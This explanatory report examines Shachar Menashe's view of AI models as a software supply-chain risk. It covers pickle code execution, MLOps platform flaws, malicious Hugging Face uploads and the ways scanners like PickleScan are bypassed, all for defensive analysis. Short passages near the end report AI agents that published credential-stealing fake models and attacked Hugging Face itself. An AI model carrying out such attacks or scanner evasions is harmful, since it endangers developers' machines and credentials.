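# Shachar Menashe on AI models as part of the software supply chain

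## Menashe's starting point: loading a model can run code

Shachar Menashe is vice president of security research at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and checking software packages. He argues that the AI models people download from public sites belong to the software supply chain, meaning the outside code, tools and files that go into a piece of software and how they get there. He includes models because many model files can run code on the computer that opens them.

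Menashe came to AI from low-level security work. According to *Shachar Menashe* (2024), his speaker biography for the Black Hat security conference, he led a team at the research company NorthBit, then was responsible for operating-system security at Magic Leap, the augmented-reality firm that bought NorthBit, and then became a vice president at the security company Vdoo. He joined JFrog when it acquired Vdoo in June 2021. On his slides he calls himself a "binary reverse engineer", someone who works out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code.

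Menashe stated most of his views on AI models in 2024. He gave the fullest account that August in his Black Hat USA talk, *From MLOps to MLOops*, which presented research by his colleagues Ori Hollander, Natan Nehorai and Uriya Yavnieli. JFrog's blog has a written version and two follow-up posts under his name, all using "we" for the team. The security publication teiss also ran an article under his name, *Machine learning operations*, and the press quoted him a few times.

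His later statements relate only loosely to models. JFrog's author page for him, *Shachar Menashe*, lists two posts from 2026, one on how quickly attackers turn a published fix into an attack and one on a run of security incidents in October. His warning of "a false sense of security", made when JFrog (2026) announced its yearly report in May, was about attackers who hijack developers' tools and build systems.

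JFrog sells the kind of checks Menashe recommends. Anyone with Python can confirm that a model file can run code, so that claim doesn't depend on trusting the company. Claims about how much checking companies need deserve more caution.

### Packages, models and pickle files

Developers build much of their software from other people's code. They download it in packages from registries, which are public sites such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The packages a program needs to work are called its dependencies. Packages have dependencies of their own, so one bad package can affect many programs. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) describes how attackers in the 2025 Shai-Hulud attack compromised a handful of popular packages and reached thousands of projects through routine updates.

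Much of the security work on dependencies deals with programmers' accidental mistakes. When someone finds one, it gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and the fix is usually a newer version. But somebody built or altered a malicious package to do harm, so updating to a newer version may install the harmful code. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that programs use to reach AI services, and two of the versions on PyPI contained their code. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, that code collected login credentials and left a lasting back door.

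Model hubs distribute trained AI models, as registries distribute packages. The largest hub is Hugging Face. A trained model is held in memory as data structures, mostly very large arrays of numbers. To share it, its maker has to convert those structures into a file, and the user's computer has to rebuild them. Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* warns that some model file formats, pickle in particular, let a file run arbitrary code.

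Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file holds a series of instructions that Python carries out one after another to rebuild the object. Some of these instructions look up a function by name and call it, because complicated objects often need a function to put them back together. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, so an attacker can choose one that passes commands to the operating system. Those commands run while the file is loading, before the user has asked the model for anything.

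This danger was already known in 2024. Python's manual carries the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." *Never a dill moment* (2021), a study of pickle in machine learning by the security firm Trail of Bits, quotes that warning and notes that security specialists had long known of the danger. Menashe's team then looked for the same behaviour in other formats and examined how far an attacker could get inside a company once the file had been opened.

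### "(Some) Models are code"

Menashe put his central claim on a slide as "(Some) Models are code!!!" and sorted common file formats underneath it. Pickle, Dill, Joblib, NumPy, TorchScript and Keras H5 can run code when loaded. Protobuf, safetensors, TFLite, MsgPack and PMML are designed not to. Safetensors, for instance, stores only numbers and descriptive data.

The bracketed "some" matters because the claim is false for safetensors files without it. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), the written version of the talk, shortens the claim to "Models are code!", and Menashe's own closing slide also drops the qualifier. The paper does say that most model formats in use support automatic code execution on loading, but that doesn't tell us how many of the models people download are in those formats.

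To show that the problem goes beyond pickle, the researchers rigged a model in the Keras H5 format so that loading it opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might choose. The user in this demonstration only asks a library to load a model, which is not careless by ordinary standards.

JFrog's follow-up post from November 2024, *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, compares loading such a model to installing an npm or PyPI package with a post-installation script, which runs automatically once the package is installed. This is the strongest part of the case for calling models dependencies, because in both cases a person fetches a component and its maker's code runs with that person's permissions. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, independently describes malicious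 models that run unauthorised code to steal data or open access to critical systems. However, Hugging Face notes that code inside model files is not always malicious, and the same is true of installation scripts.

### What gets a CVE and what does not

The Black Hat study covered six popular open-source MLOps platforms, software that companies use to train, store and run machine-learning models. These platforms offer some mix of three features. Pipelines are scripts that retrain and release models automatically. A model registry is a company's internal store of its models and their versions. Model serving is when a server loads a model and uses it to answer queries.

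Menashe divides the dangers into inherent risks, which come from a format or process working as its designers intended, and implementation flaws, which are faults in a particular product that its makers can fix.

JFrog explains the difference with an imaginary Python package. It offers a function, with "unpickle" in its name, that takes some text, extracts pickled data from it and opens the data. If the input is hostile, the attacker's code runs. The general view is that the package should not get a CVE, because Python's manual already warns about pickle, the function's name describes what it does, and in most cases nobody could "fix" it without destroying its purpose. The responsibility therefore falls on the user, and with inherent risks like this one, JFrog says, "either you know about them or you don't". The team argues that this works tolerably for experienced Python programmers, but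 that machine learning is new enough that many users don't know which actions are unsafe.

Malicious models are the best-known inherent risk. Loading a dataset can also run malicious code, but this is much rarer. Until mid-2024, Hugging Face's own Datasets library by default ran a Python script from the repository it was downloading, although most people would think of a dataset as a plain table. The researchers found no other library that did this, and Hugging Face has since changed the default so that users must explicitly allow such scripts.

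The notebook escape takes place in JupyterLab, a web application where data scientists do much of their work, writing code in blocks and seeing the results underneath. Those results can include JavaScript, which can do anything the JupyterLab page can, including run Python. A script hidden in a result can therefore add a new block of Python and run it. The team found a way to get such a script into a result through MLflow, a widely used platform that copied text from a settings file into an error message without sanitizing it. That bug did get a CVE. It would have been a moderate problem in most web applications, but inside a notebook it gave an attacker control of the machine.

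Missing authentication was the starkest implementation flaw. In their default configuration, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone who could reach them over the network run code through the pipeline feature without logging in. The other main class of implementation flaw is container escape. Platforms often load models inside a container, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the server. KServe isolated each model well, and the researchers could not get from one to another without a separate flaw in the operating system. Seldon Core kept all its models in the same container, so a single malicious model could alter or copy the others.

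The division is useful but less clear than the slides suggest. Ray, a platform for running AI workloads, also accepted jobs without a login. It got a CVE, which its maintainers disputed because their documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks. JFrog accepts the same defence for pickle, whose documentation also warns users, but calls it unreasonable for Ray because few companies can meet the condition. Attackers did go on to exploit thousands of Ray servers. The December instalment of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes a CVE for code that runs when H2O, another platform, imports a hostile model, yet argues that pickle needs no CVE for the same behaviour. The distinction seems to depend on whether users have had fair warning, and people can disagree about that.

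A common way to check dependencies is to list every component with its version number and compare the list with the CVE catalogue. If a data scientist downloads a malicious pickle model, this check finds nothing wrong. The model has no entry because nobody files a CVE for a hostile upload, and the library that opens it has none because it is working as designed. The check misses malicious packages for the same reason, and only 40% of organisations in the survey behind JFrog's 2026 report had adopted detection for those. It also misses some ordinary flaws. According to JFrog, most cases of missing authentication get no CVE. A serious hole in the ZenML platform's cloud service didn't get one either, because it was a hosted service.

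Menashe does not always use "malicious model" in this sense. In teiss he describes malicious models as ones that somebody has weaponised or crafted "to produce biased or harmful outputs", and malicious datasets as poisoned training data. The harm then comes from what the model has learned, which is stored in backdoored weights, and the file may contain no code. Later in the same article he returns to pickle and code execution. The analogy with an installation script supports only his warnings about code, and a company that read the article quickly could think that one kind of check covers both dangers.

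### From one download to the whole company

The talk's main attack scenario combines an inherent risk with an implementation flaw. An attacker uploads an attractive-looking model to a public hub. When a data scientist at a company loads it, which takes about three lines of code, the attacker's program runs inside the company's network.

From there the attacker targets the model registry, which may not require a login. If it does, the data scientist's computer probably has the credentials stored on it, and if not, there may be a software flaw to exploit. Once in control, the attacker adds hidden code to every model in the registry. When colleagues and servers request the latest version of their usual models, they run the attacker's code. Menashe called this an "ML Worm" and demonstrated it on stage.

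It was a demonstration, and it depends on conditions that a given company may not meet. The registry has to let one stolen account overwrite everyone's models. The models also have to be in formats that can run code, since the attacker could not add the code if the registry accepted only safetensors. The scenario does show that checking files at the company's border is not enough, because staff trust the internal registry more than they trust any public hub.

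### A young field, then and now

Menashe's slides list 20 CVEs in 13 components that JFrog disclosed in 2024, and the written version gives the total as more than 20. By November the count had reached 22 vulnerabilities in 15 projects. He attributes the vulnerabilities to the newness of the platforms, the oldest open-source ones being about five years old, and to the fact that "AI experts are NOT security experts". Mitchell (2024), in *JFrog exposes vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms*, quotes him comparing the state of MLOps security to the early days of Python and saying that most people who build AI systems "don't know what they don't know" about the threats.

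To support this, he compared MLflow with Jenkins, a long-established tool for automating software builds. Over the two years before the talk, MLflow had 15 critical and 23 high-severity CVEs, while Jenkins had 2 critical and 9 high-severity ones. Those figures are now out of date, and they were always an imperfect measure, because CVE counts rise when researchers start looking, and in 2024 many researchers, including JFrog's, had just started looking at AI.

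Researchers have continued to find flaws. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found vulnerabilities in AI libraries that led NVIDIA and Salesforce to issue high-severity CVEs, and Salesforce released its fix in July 2025. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a survey by Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), reports in its January 2026 version that the big commercial platforms also have weaknesses. IBM researchers showed that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data or steal models on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. Neither work repeats the comparison with Jenkins, so they are evidence that the problem persists, but not of whether it is growing or shrinking.

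In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing packages and other software files, within days of the fix. SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release* includes a warning that the attackers had been creating administrator tokens for themselves. This matches the registry takeover in Menashe's scenario, at least up to the point where the attacker starts changing files. Artifactory is an established product from a company that sells security, so youth and inexperience can't explain the flaw.

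## Malicious models on Hugging Face compared with malicious npm and PyPI packages

### The models JFrog found in 2024

Menashe's attack scenario starts with someone uploading a malicious model to a public hub. In 2024, JFrog was already scanning every new model on Hugging Face for such uploads several times a day. In JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, researcher David Cohen reported that the scans had found about 100 models with harmful payloads (the part of a file that does the attacker's work). JFrog told the news site Ars Technica that 10 of them were "truly malicious".

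Cohen's main example was goober2, a model from a new user named baller423. When loaded, it used pickle to run code that opened a reverse shell, meaning the victim's computer connected to an outside address and waited for commands. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, so Cohen suspected that researchers were behind it. After the model disappeared, the same payload turned up under another user's name, pointing to a data centre. That model's page had a warning not to download it.

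To learn what the attackers wanted, JFrog connected to one of their servers from a honeypot, an isolated computer stocked with fake credentials and the programs a data scientist would use. No commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day.

Cohen concluded that most of the supposedly malicious payloads came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws. Some payloads only opened the calculator, and JFrog's own team had uploaded one of the models that ran code. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that all 100 models held real, harmful payloads, and the figure of 10 seems a better guide to criminal activity. The closest thing to victims were users who reported another model as dangerous. Cohen inferred from the reports that the model had harmed them, but they may only have spotted the payload.

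Adrian Wood, a security tester who blogs as 5stars217, gives a similar account in *Practicalities of Malicious Models*. He recognised some of his own payloads in articles about malicious models, and thinks that many of the malicious files on Hugging Face come from people paid to test security.

### What the 2026 counts can show

The newer figures come from an unsigned company report, JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, which covers uploads and detections in 2025. RubyGems and NuGet, included below for comparison, are the package registries for Ruby and Microsoft's .NET.

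| Registry or hub | New items in 2025 | Malicious items found in 2024 | Malicious items found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.4 million | no count | 495 |
| npm | 405,000 | 31,132 | 171,592 |
| PyPI | 126,000 | no count | no count |
| RubyGems | 5,100 | 190 | 785 |
| NuGet | 62,000 | 671 | 19 |

The number of new models on Hugging Face rose 41% in a year. The 495 malicious models are about 0.035% of the 1.4 million new ones, or one in every 2,800. This rate is rough, partly because JFrog sometimes describes the 1.4 million as models and sometimes as models and datasets. If the figure includes datasets, the rate for models alone is higher. The rate could also be too high, because some of the 495 may be tests. JFrog says they carried live payloads such as reverse shells, credential theft and system commands, but the calculator trick of 2024 was also a system command, and there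 is no breakdown by who uploaded the models.

The same division for npm would make 42% of new packages malicious. This is almost certainly wrong, because the two npm figures count different things. The number of new packages fell by 66% in 2025, and JFrog suggests that npm may have got better at blocking junk when people try to publish it. If so, many malicious packages could be counted as detections but not as new packages. Hijacked packages also distort the result, because they can be years old when an attacker adds harmful code.

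A campaign called Big Red published about 80,000 npm packages. They carried no payload aimed at users, and JFrog thinks the campaign may have been a dry run. If the npm total includes all of them, they make up nearly half of it. The npm figure therefore seems to include packages with no direct payload, while the Hugging Face figure covers only models with live payloads. Without Big Red, the number of malicious npm packages would still have roughly tripled, but not risen by the advertised 451%. JFrog attributes the rise to three hijack campaigns, but its own figures don't support this, since those campaigns involved just over 1,000 packages in total.

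The number of malicious packages on PyPI can only be estimated indirectly. JFrog's announcement, which appears in CIO Influence's *The Hidden Costs of AI at Scale*, gives a total of 177,000 new malicious packages. Subtracting the registries with published counts leaves roughly 4,000 for PyPI and everything else. If most of those were on PyPI, it would have had several times as many malicious packages as Hugging Face had malicious models, while adding less than a tenth as many new items as Hugging Face did. This is a guess based on a rounded total.

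Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* puts the 2025 total at more than 454,600 across npm, PyPI, Hugging Face and two other registries, over two and a half times JFrog's figure. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that most were on npm, where a single account published over 150,000 within days, so one account can substantially change a year's total.

We also can't tell from these reports how fast malicious models are increasing. The 2026 edition says JFrog is tracking Hugging Face for the first time, yet the previous edition, JFrog's *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025), had already reported a "roughly 6.5x" increase in malicious models during 2024, without giving a count. JFrog's press release for that edition (2025) called it a fivefold increase. Without a count for 2024, we have nothing to compare the 495 with. We can't use Cohen's 100 because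 it was a running total, not a one-year figure.

### Attacks that rely on names

A common way to get people to install a malicious package from a registry is typosquatting, which means giving the package a name very close to that of a popular one. JFrog's product documentation page *Malicious Package Detection* lists typosquatting and code that runs immediately on installation among the signs the company's scanners look for in new packages.

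The method is also easy to use on Hugging Face, where a model's full name consists of the author's name and the model's name. An attacker can copy the model's name exactly and change only the author's. In May 2026 somebody did this to OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script.

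The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository, and ran the command in a hidden window. On Windows machines, the command started a chain of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The format of the model file made no difference because the user started the attack by running the script.

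The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked machine-made, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script. Several were named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

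Wood has had more success with fake organisations than with fake models. Anyone can create an organisation page on Hugging Face under any unclaimed name, including that of a real company. An attacker can then invite the company's employees, who receive an official-looking email from Hugging Face. Some employees find the page themselves and ask to join. Once they upload their models, the attacker can change them, which is far easier than persuading people to download a stranger's file. Wood calls this the most effective way he has found to get malicious models to people, and suggests that Hugging Face require an email address from the company's domain.

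Attackers can also take over a name that people already trust. Unit 42 found that when an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. An attacker can then upload a malicious model under the old name, and programs that still request the original will download the replacement. If the original was deleted with the account, those programs will fail until the attacker replaces it, so somebody may notice. It is worse if a company moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new account and the programs keep working. The redirect stops when the attacker registers the old name.

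The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Both still listed models whose authors were no longer on Hugging Face. The team registered some of those authors' names, uploaded models containing reverse shells, and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. On Google's service, the environment was a container with limited access to other systems. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have left.

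This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed their back doors afterwards. But they also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Developers can avoid the problem by requesting an exact version of a model, as careful developers do with packages.

### Hijacked accounts and leaked tokens

The worst npm incidents of 2025 came from attackers taking control of real packages. In the Qix campaign, attackers hijacked 25 packages, and users downloaded the compromised versions more than 2.5 million times. The packages hijacked that year included Debug, the npm package JFrog's customers requested most often. An attacker who takes over a package like that reaches all its existing users at once, without having to trick anyone with a misleading package name.

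The s1ngularity campaign leaked 83,000 secrets (passwords, keys and other credentials) through only eight packages. It began with a mistake in a project's automated build system on GitHub, which copied the title of a proposed code change straight into a command. This let the attacker write a command as the title. The system also had more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used them to start a second process that held the project's npm publishing token, a string of characters that lets a program act for an account without a password. With the token, the attacker could publish malicious packages under the project's name.

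Wood expects the same to happen on Hugging Face, because replacing a popular model is the obvious way to reach many people. The fake Privacy Filter was a copy under a different author's name, and no known hijack of a popular model has come close to the scale of Qix. The means for such a hijack may already be available, though. When JFrog searched public repositories for exposed tokens in 2025, it found 524 for Hugging Face, of which 454 (87%) still worked, compared with 18.5% across all token types. It found 54 for npm, of which 32 still worked.

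A working token gives access to whatever its owner has allowed. JFrog warns that this could include a company's private models and "potentially" the ability to alter them. It doesn't say how many of the 454 tokens allow changes, and a read-only token wouldn't let an attacker replace a model. About 85% of the Hugging Face tokens found the year before still worked, so owners don't seem to have become any quicker at cancelling them.

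### Installing a package and loading a model

Malicious models spread differently from malicious packages, although loading one may resemble installing the other. One npm package often brings in dozens of others, and the developer may not have heard of most of them. People usually choose a model by name, and most models do not pull in other models. In 2024, however, Cohen pointed to a CVE in Hugging Face's Transformers library that could let a harmless-looking model lead to a second, malicious one.

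Some attacks also depend on a setting that lets the loading program trust code from the repository. In November 2026, JFrog researchers found an AI agent publishing fake Llama models that contained a credential stealer. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), one method used a configuration file to direct the loading program to the attacker's Python code. The code ran only if the user had enabled the setting. It ran before the program read any weights, and one of the fake models had none.

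Some attackers use more than one kind of site. The security company ReversingLabs found a campaign that hid malware in pickle files on Hugging Face, and attackers later used the same technique on PyPI against users of Alibaba AI Labs. Checks for malicious packages must therefore cover model files too. HiddenLayer found that the fake Privacy Filter shared a web domain with an npm typosquatting campaign, and thinks the two may be connected.

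### How much harm malicious models have done

Attackers made heavy use of Hugging Face in the second half of 2026, relying more on the site being well known than on machine learning. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that in October the security company Pluto Security found large numbers of fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular fakes contained no model. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) described in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* a campaign that used pages on Hugging Face and GitHub to lead people to an infostealer.

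Victims are much harder to find. HiddenLayer explained how to clean up an infected computer but named no victims. JFrog found no sign that the fake Llama models had harmed anyone, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day the first one appeared. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads. Some could have been automated, and in the main campaign a download did no harm by itself, because the model had to show the user a command that would unpack the hidden malware.

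In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed that an AI agent had carried out a cyberattack against it, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *This one was different from anything we had handled before*. The attack was on the hub itself, so it is little evidence of how often downloading models harms people.

On npm, by contrast, one campaign leaked 83,000 secrets and another led to millions of compromised downloads. JFrog concludes that "Volume is the wrong measure of danger", since Big Red's 80,000 packages did neither kind of damage. This also applies to Hugging Face. The threat from 495 malicious models depends on whether anyone opens them, and even a rate of one in 2,800 is worrying if thousands of companies use the one malicious model.

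Companies also still use far fewer models than packages. Hugging Face's share of requests on JFrog's own platform rounds to 0%, compared with 33% for npm. Its traffic grew by 1,190% in 2025, and the number of stored Hugging Face files rose from 12,750 to 43,823, but npm had 1.62 billion. Requests are an imperfect measure of exposure, because an automated build can fetch the same package thousands of times a day, while a company may download a model once and use it for months. The platform's figures also leave out models that employees download directly. Even so, an attacker who wants to reach as many companies as possible would do better with npm.

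Menashe has criticised others in his field for exaggerating danger. When JFrog released its 2025 edition, he accused the organisations that score CVEs of acting in ways that would "inflate scores and cause an unnecessary level of panic". His team had re-examined 17 flaws officially rated Critical and lowered 15 of them, or 88%. The next year it lowered 27 out of 28. The exception, CVE-2025-1550, was in the machine-learning library Keras and let a malicious model run code on loading. "Inflate" is a strong word, because the official scores measure how bad a successful attack would be, while JFrog also considers how likely one is. JFrog sells software that assesses this likelihood.

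Malicious models deserve the same scrutiny. A reverse shell is as bad in a model file as anywhere else, but the risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to load the file. JFrog counted 495 malicious models without reporting how often they were downloaded, how many copied a trusted name, or how long they stayed online. Wood expects malicious files to keep existing "probably forever", and he worries more about the Hugging Face features that help attackers impersonate others. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. The fake Privacy Filter used a simple script that the user had to run by hand, yet it reached the top of the trending list by copying OpenAI's description and faking its popularity.

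## What model scanners and safer file formats can and cannot catch

To avoid malicious models, Menashe recommended in 2024 scanning them with PickleScan, a free program that inspects pickle files for harmful code, and preferring formats such as safetensors, which hold no code to run. Researchers, including Menashe's own colleagues, have since found many ways to get harmful code past PickleScan. The advice on formats has held up better, although many popular models still come as pickle files.

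### Scanning for known dangerous functions

PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they call against a blocklist of dangerous ones, such as those that pass commands to the operating system. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded models and, according to its *Pickle Scanning*, shows users which functions a pickle file imports.

A blocklist like this is never complete. Python comes with many functions, machine-learning libraries add more, and an attacker needs only one that the list's maintainers haven't thought of. Some functions do no harm themselves but can fetch any other function. In June 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, described such a function in Python's standard library, which gave attackers access to everything on PickleScan's blocklist. The flaw has the maximum severity score of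 10, and Vulners' *EUVD-2026-37737* lists versions before 1.0.4 as affected. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes another gap in the blocklist in the same versions.

A scanner also has to read each file exactly as the loading program will. On 6 February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanning had not flagged as unsafe. Each contained a reverse shell at the start of a pickle file that was broken further on, so the harmful code would run before Python reached the fault. PickleScan first checked that the whole file was valid, and stopped at the error without reporting the dangerous functions.

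These two models probably threatened few people. Their makers had used an unusual compression format, so PyTorch, the machine-learning library they were meant for, couldn't open them with its standard loading function. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

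JFrog's researchers then found three more flaws in PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3. According to *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), JFrog reported them on 29 June 2025, the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog published the details on 2 December. Two resembled the ReversingLabs case, because a misleading file name or a damaged archive made PickleScan fail while PyTorch loaded the file anyway. The third let an attacker refer to a blocked function indirectly, which lowered PickleScan's verdict from "dangerous" to "suspicious". JFrog calls this a complete bypass, but a user who took "suspicious" seriously would still have had a warning.

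JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. In the benchmark *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay tested three other scanners on artificial files. One of them, ModelScan, reached a verdict in 67 of 135 labelled cases, all correctly, but did not finish scanning the other 68. JFrog's rule would block the 48 malicious cases among those 68, which a company would admit if it let unfinished scans through, but it would also block the 20 harmless ones.

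The alternative to a blocklist is an allowlist, which permits only functions known to be safe. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes Fickling, a tool that can enforce an allowlist while a file loads. JFrog argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch off the protection. It prefers a blocklist that a dedicated research team keeps up to date, a service it sells. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result in *DITTO* that supports the concern about strictness. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it scanned, because its default list leaves out functions that ordinary machine-learning libraries need.

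### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. JFrog's figures for 2025 are 495 malicious models and 1.4 million new ones. A scanner that caught all 495 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 14,000 false alarms, and only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. If a second check removed 96% of the false alarms and kept every correct alert, about 560 false alarms would remain. About 47% of the alerts would then be correct, and there would be few enough to check by hand.

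Real scanners often have error rates above 1% on pickle files. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan caught every malicious file it could scan but also flagged 29% of the harmless ones. It could not scan seven malicious files that other researchers had designed to defeat scanners. ModelScan flagged only 5% of the harmless files, but it missed 8% of the malicious ones it scanned and could not scan a fifth of the collection.

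Many false alarms come from `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses it to rebuild one of its own components. A scanner that only looks for `getattr` can't tell these uses apart. Qin and colleagues examined popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 21 pickle files that the site's scan had labelled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were YOLO models.

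Their own scanner, DITTO, traces how a file uses each questionable function and then asks a language model whether that looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, although the team tested its own tool on its own collection. Even 0.7% would mean about 9,800 false alarms in the illustration above. With a smaller language model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message. As with JFrog's 2024 count, researchers have to decide whether such files are malicious.

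### JFrog's scanner and the 96% claim

In March 2025, JFrog began scanning all models on Hugging Face, which shows the results beside those of other scanners. JFrog's scanner extracts any code in a model, turns it back into readable form and examines what it does. It also checks the model's configuration files. Hugging Face says the aim is to reduce false positives, harmless files that a scanner flags as dangerous.

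In its announcement, JFrog (2025) says the scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from existing scanners on the site. The evidence is JFrog's own review of all the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe", in which it judged more than 96% to be harmless. This means that more than 96% of the alerts were false, but it doesn't show how many of those false alerts the new scanner removes. To measure that, JFrog would have to run the new scanner on the harmless models and count how many it clears. It may have done this, but the announcement reports only the share of alerts that were false and presents it as the share of false alerts removed.

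These scanners have had little outside testing. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, uploaded 11 files to Hugging Face with the site's permission and recorded each scanner's results. JFrog's scanner classified five correctly, three malicious and two harmless. It wrongly flagged two harmless Keras models because they contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom Python code. In its announcement, JFrog had criticised other scanners for this mistake.

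The scanner also missed an attack using CVE-2025-1550, the critical Keras flaw, which had been public for several weeks. Another file stayed in the queue and never got a verdict. JFrog labelled the last two files "not a model" because it did not support their format, and Hugging Face displayed both as "Safe", even though they contained working attacks.

This was a hard test, since several of the files used newly discovered flaws. The test can't confirm or refute the 96% figure, because none of the 11 files was a harmless pickle file. The benchmarks by Qin and Lan didn't include JFrog's scanner, so the figure is still supported only by JFrog's own claim.

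Even if the figure is right, users may not see much benefit. Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face's overall label for a file is the most severe result from any of its scanners. Adding JFrog's scanner can catch more malicious models, but it can't clear a harmless one that another scanner has flagged. Users still have to open the separate results and decide which scanner to trust. The overall label could even produce more false alarms, because it would include JFrog's mistakes as well as the other scanners'.

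### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format has no place for code, so nobody has to judge whether code in the model file is harmful. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the file as mainly a text header and the model's numbers.

The numbers are useless without code to combine them, and that code has to come from somewhere else, usually an established library. If it comes from the same stranger as the model, the danger returns, as with the fake Llama models.

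In the second part of his *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* series, published in December 2024, Menashe also argued that "safe" formats don't protect users from flaws in the programs that load them. He advised people never to load untrusted models, "even from Safetensors". In one of JFrog's two examples, PyTorch has a setting that is supposed to load only a model's weights, but a malicious file could still overwrite other files on the computer once the user ran the model. In the other, MLeap, a library for running models, had a similar flaw when it unpacked compressed TensorFlow models.

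Neither example involves safetensors. The PyTorch attack used TorchScript, which Menashe's own slide lists among the formats that can run code, and TensorFlow's developers say its model format is unsafe for untrusted files. The general point is still sound, because any program that reads files can have bugs. But such bugs are implementation flaws, whereas pickle's danger is inherent, so the post doesn't undermine the advice to prefer safetensors.

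The evidence that formats describing a whole model as text are unsafe is stronger. Digregorio and colleagues found six new flaws in Keras and in Skops, a Hugging Face library for sharing another kind of model. Each flaw let an attacker run code when a model was loaded. Some arose because the text could name Python functions for the program to fetch, much as a pickle file does. The developers fixed all six, but Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Users still tend to trust safety labels. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 83% worried about malicious code when Keras's "safe mode" was off and 15% when it was on.

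Converting an old model to safetensors can also be risky, because the converter has to open the original file. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious pickle file to take over a service on Hugging Face that converted models to safetensors. The attacker could then have used the service's account to propose altered files for other people's repositories. The safetensors file would contain no code, but the attacker could have changed its weights.

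### How common pickle files still are

Hugging Face made safetensors its default format in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). PyTorch changed its default later, in version 2.6. Its standard loading function now accepts only weights and a short list of approved functions unless the user turns the restriction off. This protects people who have never heard of pickle, which scanners and warnings in manuals don't do reliably.

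Some models don't work with the new default. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loading would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models keep working. Users of those libraries then rely on scanners again, and may not know it.

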